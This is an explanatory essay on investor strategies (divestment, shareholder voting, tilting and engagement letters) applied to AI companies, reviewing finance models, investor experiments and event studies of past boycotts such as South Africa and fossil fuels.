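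Concentrating divestment on one company doesn't help. Suppose the company makes up 3 percent of the market and has a correlation of only 0.5 with the rest. If investors with 20 percent of wealth refused to hold its stock, its cost of capital would rise by about 3 basis points, because other investors would have so little extra stock to absorb.

Small changes in required returns can still move share prices visibly, because a shareholder's profits arrive over many years. If the average wait is 20 years, an extra 19 basis points a year lowers the price by nearly 4 percent. Executives with a lot of stock would dislike that, but they could also benefit if their stock awards have a fixed dollar value, because each award would then buy more shares, with a higher expected return. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2024) cites work by Davies and Van Wesep on such awards.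 It also cites price studies that find much larger effects from exclusion than this formula predicts.

### When refusing new money matters

Refusing to buy new shares and bonds has the same problem, since other investors will usually buy them. Berk and van Binsbergen see more promise in funding projects that lose money, since these happen only if an investor accepts the loss. For example, an investor worried about AI could finance safety tools that no ordinary investor would fund.

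Refusing to fund a company has more effect when other funders are hard to find. In an earlier version of their paper, Edmans and colleagues describe a model by Landier and Lovo in which a company has to search for investors and may not find another if it loses one. The company then has a reason to limit the harm it does, to keep the money it has been promised. Lending can work like this, since a bank that knows a borrower well is hard to replace, and coal companies shrank when their banks adopted policies against lending to them.

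Anthropic was nowhere near this position when it went public. A start-up that depends on a few specialist investors is closer to it, as is a data centre developer whose bonds compete with hundreds of billions of dollars of similar ones, especially if the project barely covers its costs. The trustees might therefore have more effect by refusing to lend to a struggling developer than by selling Alphabet shares, but only if the developer's other lenders also hesitated.

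### Why a small shareholder votes for the clean option

A shareholder vote can change a company's behavior directly, rather than through its share price. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares voting with divestment in a model where every company pollutes unless it pays to stop. Each company's pollution does harm worth *h* to people around the world and costs the company *d* to stop, so society gains from stopping it if *h* is greater than *d*.

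Broccardo and colleagues use λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1, for how much an investor in their model cares about other people. Someone with a λ of 0.1 will give up a dollar if doing so brings other people a net gain of more than $10. Someone with a λ of 0 cares only about her own money.

Shapira and Zingales give the example of the chemical company DuPont, which chose in 1984 to release PFOA, a toxic chemical, into the Ohio River rather than pay to incinerate it. Using court documents, they estimate that incineration would have cost $19 million and that the pollution caused $350 million in harm.

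If one person had owned all of DuPont, she would have paid the whole $19 million herself, and would have chosen incineration only if her λ was above 0.054. The Bronfman family owned about 20 percent. Incineration would have cost them $3.8 million and brought everyone else a net gain of $335 million, so they needed a λ of about 0.01. (Broccardo and colleagues stress that this is a hypothetical calculation and that they have no evidence the family took part in the decision.)

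An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market owns about one hundred-millionth of every company. Incineration costs her 19 cents and brings other people $331 million, so she will vote for it even if her λ is only one billionth.

The more diversified a shareholder is, the smaller her stake in the company and the less she loses if it cleans up, but the harm that the vote could prevent stays the same. Once her loss is negligible, she only compares *h* with *d*, as a benevolent government would. Broccardo and colleagues assume that people vote for the outcome they want, as if their vote were decisive. If people with any positive λ hold more than half of the votes, the company cleans up whenever *h* exceeds *d*, and every shareholder bears part of the cost, including those who voted against. Broccardo and colleagues compare this to a tax, which pays for public goods that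 nobody would pay for alone.

The result also holds when an investor votes on all her companies at once, because the benefits add up along with the losses. But it can fail if the total loss is large enough to hurt her financially. A pension fund with 35 percent of its shares in AI might vote for stricter safety at one company but hesitate to vote for a slowdown at all of them, even if the slowdown would be good for the world.

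Putting the proposal on the ballot also costs money. Broccardo and colleagues suggest that a green fund could pay for this and charge its investors a fee. In the DuPont case, if each proposal cost $1 million, only people with a λ above 0.003 would join the fund. That threshold is much higher than one billionth, but still low.

### Why divesting takes more conviction

If a tenth of investors announce that they will hold only clean companies, and every company faces DuPont's choice, some companies will clean up to attract them. Clean and dirty companies must then sell for the same price, or managers would keep switching to whichever was worth more. In the model, that price is $1.9 million lower than before, a tenth of the clean-up cost. But a clean company earns $19 million less than a dirty one. So selfish investors buy dirty companies at a discount, while divestors pay the same price for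 less profitable ones.

Voting spreads the cost of the clean-up across all shareholders, but a divestor bears nearly the full cost of any change her money brings about. Broccardo and colleagues show that nobody will divest unless λ × *h* is at least three quarters of *d*, where λ is the weight an investor puts on others' welfare, *h* is the harm the clean-up would avoid, and *d* is what the clean-up would cost. In the DuPont case, λ would have to be at least about 0.04. A divestor must therefore be willing to give up 19 cents to provide others with a benefit of $4.70, whereas a diversified voter can support a benefit of $331 million for the same 19 cents.

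Even above that threshold, an investor may wait for others. If nobody has a λ above 0.054, it is always possible that nobody divests, because each person's sacrifice does too little on its own. Each person who divests makes it more worthwhile for the next, so a large investor can lead many others to divest. But if everyone's λ is below 0.04, even a sale by Norway's sovereign wealth fund won't lead anyone else to divest. In a summary of their paper, Broccardo and colleagues say that at the levels of concern seen in experiments, nobody in the model divests unless the pollution is extremely harmful.

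Those who do divest have a less than proportional effect, so fewer than 10 percent of companies clean up when 10 percent of investors leave. In the model, the first divestors change nothing if cleaning up costs more than the premium that investors earn for bearing the company's risk. If it costs five times that premium, 80 percent of investors have to leave before the first company responds. Divestment is therefore more likely to work when meeting the demand costs the company little. An AI company might publish its safety tests to avoid a small drop in its share price, but it probably wouldn't delay its next AI model for a year.

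The case for divestment is stronger for AI than for DuPont in one way, because the threshold falls as the harm grows and investors who fear a catastrophe think the harm is enormous. Suppose that precautions costing a company $10 billion would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000. That would save 80,000 lives on average, worth $800 billion at $10 million each. The threshold for divesting would then be a λ of about 0.009, less than a quarter of the DuPont figure. A moderately altruistic investor who believed these numbers might therefore sell in the hope of changing the company. The calculation gives no reason to sell to investors who think the danger is imaginary.

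### Whether the voting result holds for AI companies

In the model, shareholders decide what the company does by binding vote, but Edmans and colleagues point out that no such vote exists. A large advisory vote might still embarrass the board, but the model doesn't measure how much. *Socially-Minded Investors and Corporate Behavior* (Fox and Patel, 2026) examines whether investors willing to accept lower returns affect companies under existing law, and whether the law should give them more influence.

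The model's prediction also depends on a majority of votes belonging to people who care about others, though almost any degree of concern is enough. But most people own shares through funds, and a fund manager may believe the law requires them to vote in clients' financial interests. The manager may then vote as if λ were zero, even if every client's λ is positive. Some managers have begun to ask clients how they want to vote, or to let them vote directly, which would bring real voting closer to the model.

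Disagreement about the size of the harm is a bigger problem. DuPont's pollution did about 18 times as much harm as it would have cost to prevent, so prevention would have been worthwhile even if either figure were moderately wrong. Estimates of the danger from AI differ far more than that. Suppose one shareholder thinks the $10 billion of precautions would reduce the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and another thinks one in 10 million. On the second estimate, the precautions would save 800 lives on average, worth $8 billion, which is less than they cost. The two shareholders could therefore vote in opposite ways even if they are equally altruistic. Winning such a vote depends on persuading shareholders about the facts, which the model assumes they already know.

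The cost is also harder to define for an AI company. When a company in the model cleans up, it produces as much as before, so its customers lose nothing. An AI company that slows down may delay useful medicines as well as dangerous systems, and *d* should include that loss. Broccardo and colleagues warn that shareholders who count only the harm will vote for policies that are too strict. The companies in the model also can't take customers from each other. If a careful AI company loses customers to a careless one, a successful vote prevents less harm than it seems to, and could increase the harm. A policy that all companies had to follow would avoid this, but a vote at one company can't impose it.

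A founder with enough votes can block any shareholder proposal. Broccardo and colleagues give Facebook as an example of a company where engagement is infeasible, because Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes. Like the Bronfmans, but to a greater degree, a founder bears a large part of the cost of any precaution, so he will choose it only if he cares much more about other people than a diversified shareholder would need to. Founders in the model also have a motive to take control, because investors will pay less for the company when it first sells shares if they expect future shareholders to vote for expensive clean-ups. Broccardo and colleagues observe that founders may therefore make later engagement harder by adopting dual-class shares or requiring more than a simple majority.

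Even if shareholder votes were binding and no founder controlled the company, a takeover could reverse a vote to stop polluting. Suppose a company is worth $1,000 million if it pollutes and $981 million if it doesn't. After shareholders vote to stop, a selfish bidder offers $990 million and warns that anyone who refuses will get less if the bid succeeds. Each small shareholder accepts because her own refusal wouldn't stop the bid, and the new owner resumes polluting. Takeover defences make this difficult at American companies, the size of the big AI companies makes it harder, and dual-class shares would block the bidder as well as the voters.

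### When most investors don't care

Broccardo and colleagues find that selling does better than voting if most investors are selfish (λ = 0). Suppose 30 percent of shareholders are willing to pay for precautions and the rest are selfish. The 30 percent lose every vote, so their engagement achieves nothing. If they divest, they may lower the share price enough to make a few companies take precautions, though never as many as society would want. The trustees' situation may be closer to this case than to the one with a concerned majority, particularly if most shareholders think AI is already safe enough.

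Selling may also change what people believe. The model leaves this out because it takes people's concern for others as fixed, which Broccardo and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their analysis. A shareholder vote might make the news twice, when shareholders file the proposal and when the company counts the votes. A divestment campaign can make the news every time a well-known university or pension fund joins. Broccardo and colleagues think this makes selling better than voting at spreading information and putting pressure on people who don't care, so a determined minority might reasonably prefer it.

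They add that a campaign can succeed whether or not its goal is good. In their model, very altruistic investors can force a clean-up that costs more than the harm it prevents, even without publicity. Voters who weigh the costs would reject such a clean-up, but divestors can impose part of it without a majority. If the danger from AI is small, a successful divestment campaign could do more harm than good.

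Divestors also have trouble keeping their promises. Once a company has cleaned up, divestors would do better to sell it and buy a dirty one at the same price. A company that expects this has no reason to clean up. Norway's sovereign wealth fund can make a believable promise because it regularly publishes what it owns. The teacher with ten shares can't, but trustees could publish their holdings each year.

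### Holding the better companies in a bad industry

Trustees who refuse to hold any AI company give none of them a reason to improve, because they won't buy shares whatever the companies do. Edmans and colleagues compare this to paying a manager a flat salary. The alternative, known as tilting, is to buy shares in a harmful company if it takes steps to reduce the harm.

Their model has one harmful company that is raising money to grow, and one investor large enough to move its share price. Exclusion lowers the price, so the company raises less and does less harm. Buying after a reform raises the price and rewards the manager, but it also helps the company grow. Suppose exclusion would reduce total harm from 100 to 95, while buying would increase it to 105 if the harm from each unit of business stayed the same. If the reform cuts the harm per unit by 20 percent, total harm after buying is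 84, which is better than exclusion. Exclusion and buying lead to equal harm when the reform cuts the harm per unit by about 9.5 percent.

Edmans and colleagues therefore suggest exclusion for industries such as controversial weapons, where a company can do little to reduce the harm, and tilting for fossil fuels, where companies can develop clean energy. AI companies seem closer to fossil fuel companies, because they can secure their models against theft, test them for dangerous abilities and hold them back until the tests are finished. It is hard to say whether these measures would cut the danger by 9.5 percent or by much less. To someone who thinks any sufficiently powerful system will escape human control, an AI company looks more like a maker of controversial weapons.

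Tilting, like exclusion, works only if the investor can move the share price. If other investors will trade the shares at almost no discount, buying them barely rewards the manager. In the model, the investor must promise to buy more shares when the reform costs more or the manager cares less about the share price. The investor must also promise to buy more when other investors are less sensitive to risk, because each purchase then moves the price less. Edmans and colleagues add a trader who buys half of whatever shares the responsible investor leaves. This trader weakens both strategies, but weakens exclusion more because it leaves more shares to buy. If the trustees adopt either strategy, the effect on the share price will be negligible unless many other funds do the same.

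A promise to buy can also be hard to believe. Suppose the investor cares only about reducing harm. The company still does some harm after it reforms, and buying its shares would help it grow, so she has no reason to keep her promise. The manager foresees this and doesn't reform. A promise from an investor who also wants profits is more believable, because she will want to buy shares anyway, and more of them if the company has reformed. Pension trustees have a legal duty to care about returns, which gives them some credibility. In the newest version of their paper, Edmans and colleagues assume that no investor can commit to future trades. They find that the company reforms only when the investor's social concern is moderate.

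The 2024 version favours disclosure, because an investor who can't tell whether a company has reformed has to promise a larger reward. The newest version adds that disclosure can backfire, because the share price will then reflect the cost of the reform, making the manager less willing to carry it out. Both effects could be strong at an AI company, since outsiders can't easily check its safety claims and a proven commitment to slow down might alarm its other shareholders.

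Some recent evidence from other industries supports tilting. In *Tilting the wrong firms*, Bams and van der Kroft (2026) studied 9,130 companies in 77 countries and separated their aspirations, such as policies and targets, from their results. Among companies trying to improve, those owned more heavily by socially responsible investors had a lower cost of equity the following year, by about 27 basis points for each standard deviation of such ownership. That is about 60 times Berk and van Binsbergen's baseline figure. Companies that already performed well showed no such effect.

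The owners may not have caused the difference. Bams and van der Kroft compared each company with itself over time and used the previous year's owners, but investors may be good at choosing companies whose capital was about to get cheaper anyway. Owners could also press the companies directly, so the later improvements may not have come from share prices. No one has shown that AI companies would respond as manufacturers and utilities did.

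Bams and van der Kroft also found that responsible investors bought more of a company's shares when its aspirations rose, but didn't respond to changes in its results. The commercial ratings that many of them use also mostly measured aspirations. Investors in AI could easily rely on aspirations too, because AI companies publish plenty of safety policies and outsiders have few ways to measure the remaining danger. In the industries studied, ambitious targets tended to lead to better results, but often only after several years, which may be too slow for AI.

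## Experiments with investors and with companies

Broccardo and colleagues assume that socially responsible investors want their choices to make a difference. An investor might instead sell to keep their hands clean, whatever the effect. Market data can't easily distinguish these motives, because both lead people to sell the same shares. An experimenter can vary how much good an investment does, or whether the good depends on the investor's choice, and measure how much people will pay for the investment.

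### Paying for a donation that happens anyway

In *The moral preferences of investors* (2025), Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues auctioned shares in made-up companies for real money. They recruited 1,047 people online and kept the 832 who got a perfect score on a quiz about the rules. About 60 percent of the people from one recruitment platform said they owned stocks, compared with about a quarter of those from the other.

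Each participant started with about $2 to keep and $1 set aside for a charity of her choice. She bid for a share in each of three companies, which made profits of 50 cents to $1 per share. The first paid its whole profit to the shareholder. The second gave 10 to 50 cents of its profit to the charity. The third took 10 to 50 cents from the charity and paid it to the shareholder on top of the profit. After each bid, a computer drew a random price, and the participant bought the share at that price if her bid was higher. Under this rule, a participant does best by bidding exactly what the share is worth to her.

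For some participants, the charity gained or lost the money whether or not they bought the share, and for others only if they bought it. Suppose a share pays its owner 60 cents and the charity 40 cents. If the charity gets the 40 cents either way, someone who cares only about results should bid 60 cents, and someone who likes owning a generous company might bid more.

Participants bid 37 cents more for each extra dollar the charity received when the donation didn't depend on their purchase, and 55 cents more when it did. The difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), and Bonnefon and colleagues found no evidence that investors were seeking impact.

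The gap of 18 cents has a margin of error of about 23 cents, so the true gap could be zero or 40 cents. In a separate sample of 245 people playing for stakes five times as large, the figures were 30 and 56 cents, and again the gap wasn't significant on its own. Roughly pooling both samples gives a gap of about 20 cents, which just passes the usual test of significance. Participants clearly cared about what they owned, and they probably also cared somewhat about what their purchase did.

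Some of the other results strongly suggest that participants wanted to keep their hands clean. They lowered their bids by 46 cents for each dollar a company took from charity but raised them by only 28 cents for each dollar it gave, although this difference might be due to chance (p = 0.08). When they overpaid for a share in a generous company, the extra money went to the experimenters rather than to the charity. Giving directly to the charity would certainly have helped it, but only 174 of the 718 participants who could do so at the end did.

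### Ten times the benefit for nearly the same price

In *Do Investors Care about Impact?* (2022), Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues studied more experienced investors, mostly members of a Dutch association that protects investors' interests. The members in the main experiment were about 62 on average and typically had a net worth of €200,000 to €500,000.

The investors chose between two mutual funds with the same past return and the same risk. One fund also reduced carbon dioxide emissions, because the researchers would pay for verified projects to cut them. For about half the investors, putting €1,000 into this fund cut emissions by 0.5 tonnes, and for the others by 5 tonnes. Each investor chose seven times as the fees changed, which showed the highest extra fee they would pay for the greener fund. The researchers then invested a real €1,000 for each of ten investors picked at random, and promised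 to pay out the value after a year.

Heeb and colleagues also ran variations on this experiment. The table gives the average extra fee that investors would pay on €1,000.

| Investors and choice | Smaller benefit | Benefit ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 196 private investors, one green fund | €42.49 for 0.5 tonnes | €48.78 for 5 tonnes |
| 118 impact investors, one green fund | €48.38 for 0.5 tonnes | €49.64 for 5 tonnes |
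| Private investors, two green funds side by side | €31.09 for 0.5 tonnes | €40.07 for 5 tonnes |
| Private investors, two weaker green funds side by side | €28.01 for 0.05 tonnes | €36.89 for 0.5 tonnes |
| Private investors, higher past return instead of carbon savings | €12.82 for 0.5 points a year | €121.22 for 5 points a year |

In the main experiment, the fund that did ten times as much good attracted only €6 more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The investors had noticed the carbon figures, since 95 percent could later recall them exactly. In the last row, investors who were offered ten times the financial advantage paid nearly ten times as much, so the method can detect sensitivity to size.

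Experienced impact investors also paid almost the same for both funds, although they had all signalled that they wanted their money to do good. They came from specialist networks and wealth managers, and their median household wealth was between €1 million and €10 million. Private investors paid about 30 percent more for the better of two green funds when they saw them together, but cutting both funds' savings to a tenth barely changed what they paid.

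A fixed climate budget could explain some of the investors' behaviour in the main experiment, but not what they would pay for the weaker funds. An altruist with €45 to give might sensibly pay all of it to save either half a tonne or 5 tonnes. But investors in the main experiment thought that saving a tonne cost about €99 on average, so saving 0.05 tonnes should be worth about €5 to someone who could buy the same saving elsewhere. Investors offered that saving were willing to pay €28 for it.

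Heeb and colleagues attribute the pattern to a "warm glow", the good feeling of having chosen the greener fund. Investors who reported more of this feeling paid more, and the size of the carbon saving didn't affect how strongly they felt it.

In the charity experiment, people's bids for shares rose roughly in proportion to the size of the donation. Heeb and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to weigh a dollar for charity against a dollar of cost than to value a tonne of carbon. If so, reductions in AI risk should be even harder to value. Few investors have an intuitive sense of the difference between reducing the chance of a catastrophe by one in 100,000 and by one in 10 million, although the first does a hundred times as much good.

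### Whether giving up returns shows a concern for effects

Broccardo and colleagues support their assumption about investors' motives with field evidence from Riedl and Smeets, and from Bauer, Ruof and Smeets, that people prefer responsible investments even when they expect lower returns. *Why Do Investors Hold Socially Responsible Mutual Funds?* (Riedl and Smeets, 2017) linked administrative data on investors to a survey and to experiments with real payoffs. Investors in responsible funds expected to earn less than in conventional funds and paid higher fees. Concern for others and a wish to signal it helped explain who held the funds, while financial motives mattered less.

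This is good evidence that some investors will accept lower returns for moral reasons. But it doesn't show whether they want to avoid complicity or to do good, since either motive could lead them to give up returns. Heeb and colleagues point out that in Riedl and Smeets's study, investors with stronger social preferences were more likely to own a responsible fund but didn't put a larger fraction of their wealth into it. Someone trying to do as much good as possible would presumably care about the amount.

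Some investors may pay extra for green funds in a sincere but mistaken attempt to help the climate. Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2025), in *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing*, asked retail investors and academic experts what share of an average person's carbon footprint a €10,000 green investment would offset. The median investor said 10 percent and the median expert 2 percent, and the experts' most common answer was zero. The vast majority of the investors believed that a typical green fund has a meaningful climate impact, but most of the experts didn't. Investors who believe in that impact may still pay extra for other reasons, though.

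Most investors probably have both motives, without clearly separating them. They want an investment that does some good, don't ask how much, and tend to believe it does a lot.

Broccardo and colleagues, who model selling and voting, predict that almost nobody will divest unless the harm is very large. But people who simply dislike owning a harmful company don't need to expect their sale to have any effect, so more people may sell than the model predicts. They may also keep their promises better, since they won't be tempted to buy harmful companies again. However, they may sell when voting would do more good, and fund managers can easily attract them with products that feel virtuous but change little.

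Selling might also ease investors' consciences and make them less willing to support regulation. Kölbel, Ramelli and colleagues (2026), in *Green Investing and Political Behavior*, tested this on a representative sample of the Swiss population by offering some people the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund shortly before a referendum on a climate law. The offer didn't reduce support for climate regulation, measured by political donations and voting intentions, and a repeat in the United Kingdom gave similar results. If the trustees respond as ordinary Swiss and British people did, selling their AI shares is unlikely, on its own, to reduce their interest in lobbying governments.

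### A letter to 300 companies

Experiments on companies are much rarer, because investors seldom let researchers decide which companies to press. For *The Impact of Climate Engagement*, Heeb and Kölbel (2024) persuaded an index provider to let them decide. An index provider compiles lists of shares that funds copy. It doesn't own the shares, but removing a company from an index can lead funds to sell its shares.

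This provider had a public rule that it would drop companies without a science-based target from its climate indices over the following years. A science-based target is a plan to cut emissions that the Science Based Targets initiative, an independent organisation, has checked against the goals of the Paris climate agreement. The researchers started with 1,227 companies in the indices that appeared to have neither set such a target nor committed to one. The provider could write to only 300 of them, so the researchers chose the 300 at random within each country.

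In February 2022, the provider's chief executive wrote to the chairperson of each of the 300 companies, explaining the exclusion rule, asking the company to commit to a target by the end of the year, and offering to discuss it. When the researchers checked the initiative's public register at the end of January 2023, 63 of the 300 companies (21.0 percent) had made a commitment or set a target, compared with 146 of the 927 that got no letter (15.7 percent). A gap this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100 if the letter had no effect.

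Judging by the rate among companies that got no letter, about 47 of the 63 companies would have committed anyway, so the letter accounts for about 16 commitments. Without that comparison group, the provider could have claimed all 63 as successes.

Investors may engage companies that already planned to change, so comparing these companies with ones they left alone doesn't show whether engagement worked unless the targets were chosen at random. Asset managers often meet executives and learn their plans, and they look more effective if they ask for things that companies already intend to do. A researcher can adjust for a company's size, country or industry, but not for a plan that only its executives and a few large investors know about. Random selection spreads such plans evenly across both groups, apart from chance differences. Most other engagement studies rely on investors' own choices of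 target, so they can't rule out that the companies would have changed anyway.

The experiment measured the effect of telling companies about an existing threat of exclusion. Companies that got no letter faced the same exclusion rule, so the result doesn't show how much the rule itself achieved, or whether a letter would work without the threat of exclusion. Heeb and Kölbel conclude that selling and engagement can reinforce each other, since a company may not respond to an exclusion rule it hasn't been told about. Trustees who plan to sell unless an AI company changes should therefore tell its board early and in detail.

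The request was also easy to meet. A company only had to send a letter promising to develop a target within 24 months, though the public register would record it as "removed" if it didn't follow through. After a year, companies that got the provider's letter were no more likely to have a verified target than companies that didn't get it (4.0 percent against 4.5 percent).

The letter may have had a lasting effect. In *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action*, a working paper first issued in 2024 and since updated, Kölbel and Heeb estimate the increase in commitments and targets at 6.4 percentage points within two years. They also find that the letter reduced companies' reported emissions by about 18 percent after four years, with no detectable effect on their market value.

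The emissions result is surprisingly large. If 18 percent is the average cut across all the companies that got the letter, the extra commitments can't easily explain it. Even if the extra 6.4 percent of companies had stopped emitting, the average would have fallen by only about 6 percent. The letter may also have influenced companies that would have committed anyway, or companies that never committed. Still, the estimate needs confirming before anyone relies on its size.

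### Applying the results to trustees and AI companies

The investors in these experiments were individuals making small choices, usually with money the researchers had given them. The Dutch investors would give up about 4.5 percent of €1,000, and each had only a small chance that the choice would count. The same percentage of the trustees' $100 million is $4.5 million of their members' savings. Trustees also decide as a group, take professional advice and have legal duties to their members. The experiments don't show whether these differences might make trustees give more weight to effects than individuals do, or care more about how the fund looks.

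Participants also knew exactly what each investment would do. The trustees don't know how dangerous an AI company is, and another investor with the same motives might think the company is making the world safer. Experiments about charities and carbon show how people respond to benefits they accept as real, but they provide little evidence about how people behave when they disagree over whether there is any harm.

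The letter experiment is more encouraging for modest requests than for ambitious ones. An AI company might agree to publish its safety tests if the request were specific, an outside body checked compliance, and refusal meant losing a place in an index. Delaying a new model would cost it far more. Heeb and Kölbel also excluded 63 companies that were already under pressure from a much larger investor campaign aimed at the world's biggest emitters. The leading AI developers are more like those excluded companies than the ones that received the letter.

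Repeating the experiment on AI developers would be difficult because there are so few of them. If investors wrote to five of ten developers at random, and three of the five complied while none of the others did, the result still wouldn't be statistically significant. The ten would also watch one another, so a letter to one could affect the rest. Investors could run a large enough trial on the hundreds of companies that buy AI systems, by asking a random selection to demand safety evidence from their suppliers. That would test whether the companies respond to such letters, and perhaps eventually whether their suppliers respond to the demands.

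## Share prices and funding after investors sell

The evidence on selling comes from cases where investors chose to sell, because nobody can make pension funds sell shares in companies picked at random. Some researchers have studied share prices, and others how much new money companies raised afterwards. In most cases, share prices barely moved. But when enough banks restricted lending to coal companies, those companies borrowed less and didn't replace the money from other sources.

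### How an event study works

In an event study, researchers look at an ordinary period, such as the previous year, to see how much a share usually moves with the market. Suppose it typically moves by 1.2 percent when the market moves by 1 percent. If the market falls by 1 percent in the three days around a pension fund's announcement, the share should fall by 1.2 percent. If the share falls by 2 percent instead, the extra fall of 0.8 percentage points is its abnormal return. The three days start the day before the announcement, in case the news leaked.

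A single abnormal return means little, because share prices move for many reasons. A large company's share might easily stray 1.5 percent from its expected return on an ordinary day, or about 2.6 percent over three days. Averaging over many companies cancels out some of this variation. For 17 companies whose abnormal returns are unrelated, the average three-day fall has to exceed about 1.2 percent to stand out from chance. Averaging over 16 separate announcements as well lowers this threshold to about 0.3 percent. Companies in the same industry tend to move together, so the real thresholds are higher.

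An event study that finds no effect can rule out a large fall in the share price when investors sell, but not the small fall that economic models predict. Berk and van Binsbergen's baseline estimate, a 0.44 basis point change in the cost of capital, would lower a share price by about 0.09 percent if shareholders wait 20 years on average for their profits. An event study can also miss a fall that happened earlier because traders saw the sale coming.

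### Pension funds that sold over South Africa

Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, studied the boycott of South Africa under apartheid. In one test, they measured the three-day abnormal returns of a portfolio of 17 American companies exposed to South Africa around announcements by 16 pension funds that were selling shares in companies with business there. They found no reliable fall, even when California announced the sale of $9.5 billion.

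They also found that neither new laws against doing business in South Africa nor companies' decisions to leave had much visible effect on the share prices of American banks and companies, or on South Africa's financial markets. They did find weak evidence that institutions bought more of a company's shares after it left South Africa, as the model of Heinkel and colleagues predicts.

Teoh and colleagues explain these results by the small size of the companies' South African business. This explanation makes sense for the laws, since a company that earns 1 percent of its profits in a country loses little by leaving, but it fits the pension funds less well. A fund that sells a carmaker's shares sells its claim on the whole company, so the size of the South African branch shouldn't affect how far the price falls. Most likely, other investors bought the shares at nearly the same price.

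The weak share-price reaction to the South African laws is little evidence of how Alphabet's and Meta's shares would respond to a law restricting AI development, because such a law would threaten business on which the two companies are spending most of their cash. The weak reaction to the pension funds' sales is more relevant to AI. It depended on how easily other investors could replace the sellers, and big technology shares are among the easiest in the world to sell.

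Teoh and colleagues allow that the boycott may have raised public awareness of repression in South Africa, which their tests couldn't measure.

### Joining an ethical index

Berk and van Binsbergen tested their model on companies that joined or left FTSE4Good US, the socially responsible index they used for their baseline estimate. Using the provider's records from 2002 to 2021, they checked whether a company's share price rose in the quarter it joined and fell in the quarter it left. They controlled separately for companies joining or leaving the general FTSE US index, because those changes also attract or drive away buyers.

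Joining the ethical index raised a company's share price by about 0.24 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the rise was real, it would lower the cost of capital by only about 0.012 percentage points, again assuming a 20-year wait for profits. If membership had made capital cheaper, members should also have gone on to earn lower returns than other companies. The difference in returns was close to zero, and its sign was inconsistent.

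Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that concerned investors should buy shares and vote them. Bams and van der Kroft, who found larger effects among companies trying to improve, cite that work as a reason to doubt that cheaper capital can do much to help responsible companies grow. But Berk and van Binsbergen tested the effect of a very small share of the market. All the index funds with social or environmental aims together held a little over $200 billion, or 0.4 percent of a $50 trillion stock market. The test can't show what would happen if a fifth of investors sold.

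Klement, in *Is FTSE4Good good for the company?*, describes a study with apparently conflicting results. Shrestha and co-authors followed thousands of companies worldwide from 1999 to 2019 and found substantially higher valuations in the two years after a company joined a FTSE4Good index. But the companies also became more profitable, which a few funds buying shares can't easily cause. It is more likely that companies qualified for the index when they were already doing well.

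### The high returns of shunned shares

A boycott that lasts for decades could have an effect that a three-day test would miss. If many investors permanently refuse to own tobacco companies, the shares should be cheap relative to profits, and the investors who do own them should earn higher returns. *Social Screens and Systematic Boycott Risk* (Luo and Balvers, 2014) collects evidence that they do. It cites Hong and Kacperczyk's study of tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares from 1965 to 2006, which found that these shares earned 29 basis points a month more than comparable ones, or about 3.5 percent a year. Institutions held less of them, and fewer analysts covered them.

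If those returns measure the cost of capital, shunning raises it about 800 times as much as in Berk and van Binsbergen's baseline. A company that would otherwise need to earn 7.8 percent on a data centre would need to earn more than 11 percent.

But the returns investors earned in the past aren't necessarily the returns they demanded in advance. Tobacco companies may have done better than investors expected, for example by surviving lawsuits that investors thought would ruin them. The extra return could also compensate shareholders for risks that would worry them regardless of their moral views. Researchers cited by Luo and Balvers point to lawsuits, excise taxes, weak competition and the unusually large number of these companies that disappear from the stock market in recessions.

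Luo and Balvers think the boycott itself raises returns on the shunned shares. In their model, the investors who still hold these shares demand higher returns for risks that the shares have in common with one another but not with the rest of the market. A company's "boycott beta" measures how closely its shares follow the shunned group. Using American returns from 1999 to 2012, Luo and Balvers estimate that shares with a beta of one earn an extra 1.33 percent a month, or about 16 percent a year. The betas of 1.20 for tobacco, 0.64 for coal and 0.33 for alcohol imply extra returns of about 19, 10 and 5 percent a year.

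The published version, *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk* (2017), reports that the premium remains after accounting for lawsuits, neglect by analysts, trading difficulties and weak competition. It also finds that the premium varies with the relative wealth of socially responsible investors. This is probably the paper's best evidence, because a boycott should produce this pattern and there is no obvious reason why lawsuits would.

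The size of the premium is still hard to believe. About 11 percent of professionally managed money in the United States followed responsible-investment guidelines in 2012. With that share, Berk and van Binsbergen's baseline formula gives a premium of less than 3 basis points a year, and the estimated 16 percent a year is about 600 times as large. Fourteen years is also a short period for measuring average share returns, and the shunned group contained only about 33 companies in a typical year. The estimated premium differed from the group's actual average return by 0.56 percentage points a month, which Luo and Balvers consider acceptable.

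Timing makes these returns even harder to interpret. A growing boycott pushes share prices down, which lowers returns. Returns are higher only after the boycott stops growing. Luo and Balvers start their sample in 1999 to avoid the growth phase. An investor who looked at AI shares early in a boycott would see low returns, although the theory predicts high returns once a boycott is mature.

If Luo and Balvers are right, a boycott also raises the cost of capital for any other company whose shares move with those of the boycotted companies. A boycott of AI developers could therefore make capital more expensive for chip makers and electricity suppliers. The trustees might welcome the effect on chip makers, but probably not the effect on electricity suppliers, since hospitals and schools also need electricity.

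There is better evidence on who buys when large institutions sell. *Green Tilts* (Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor, 2023) finds that the largest institutions have increasingly favoured environmentally friendly companies, while smaller institutions and households have increasingly favoured less environmentally friendly ones. Institutions that divest usually sell only part of their holding. This makes a large effect on prices less likely, though it doesn't rule one out.

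### When a pledge matters more than the sale

In January 2017, Ireland's parliament voted in favour of a law requiring the state investment fund to sell its fossil fuel shares, and it adopted the law in July 2018. The fund had €72 million in 38 companies, including about $1.25 million in Exxon Mobil, a company then worth $354 billion. Sales this small should have had no noticeable effect on share prices.

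*Voice Through Divestment* (Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo, 2023) examined the share prices of the 40 American companies with the largest coal, oil and gas reserves. Over the seven days around each of the two votes, their shares fell by an average of 3.4 and 4.1 percent more than the market's movements would predict, which amounted to losses of $31 billion and $21 billion. The fund held shares in only 16 of the 40 companies and didn't start selling until December 2018.

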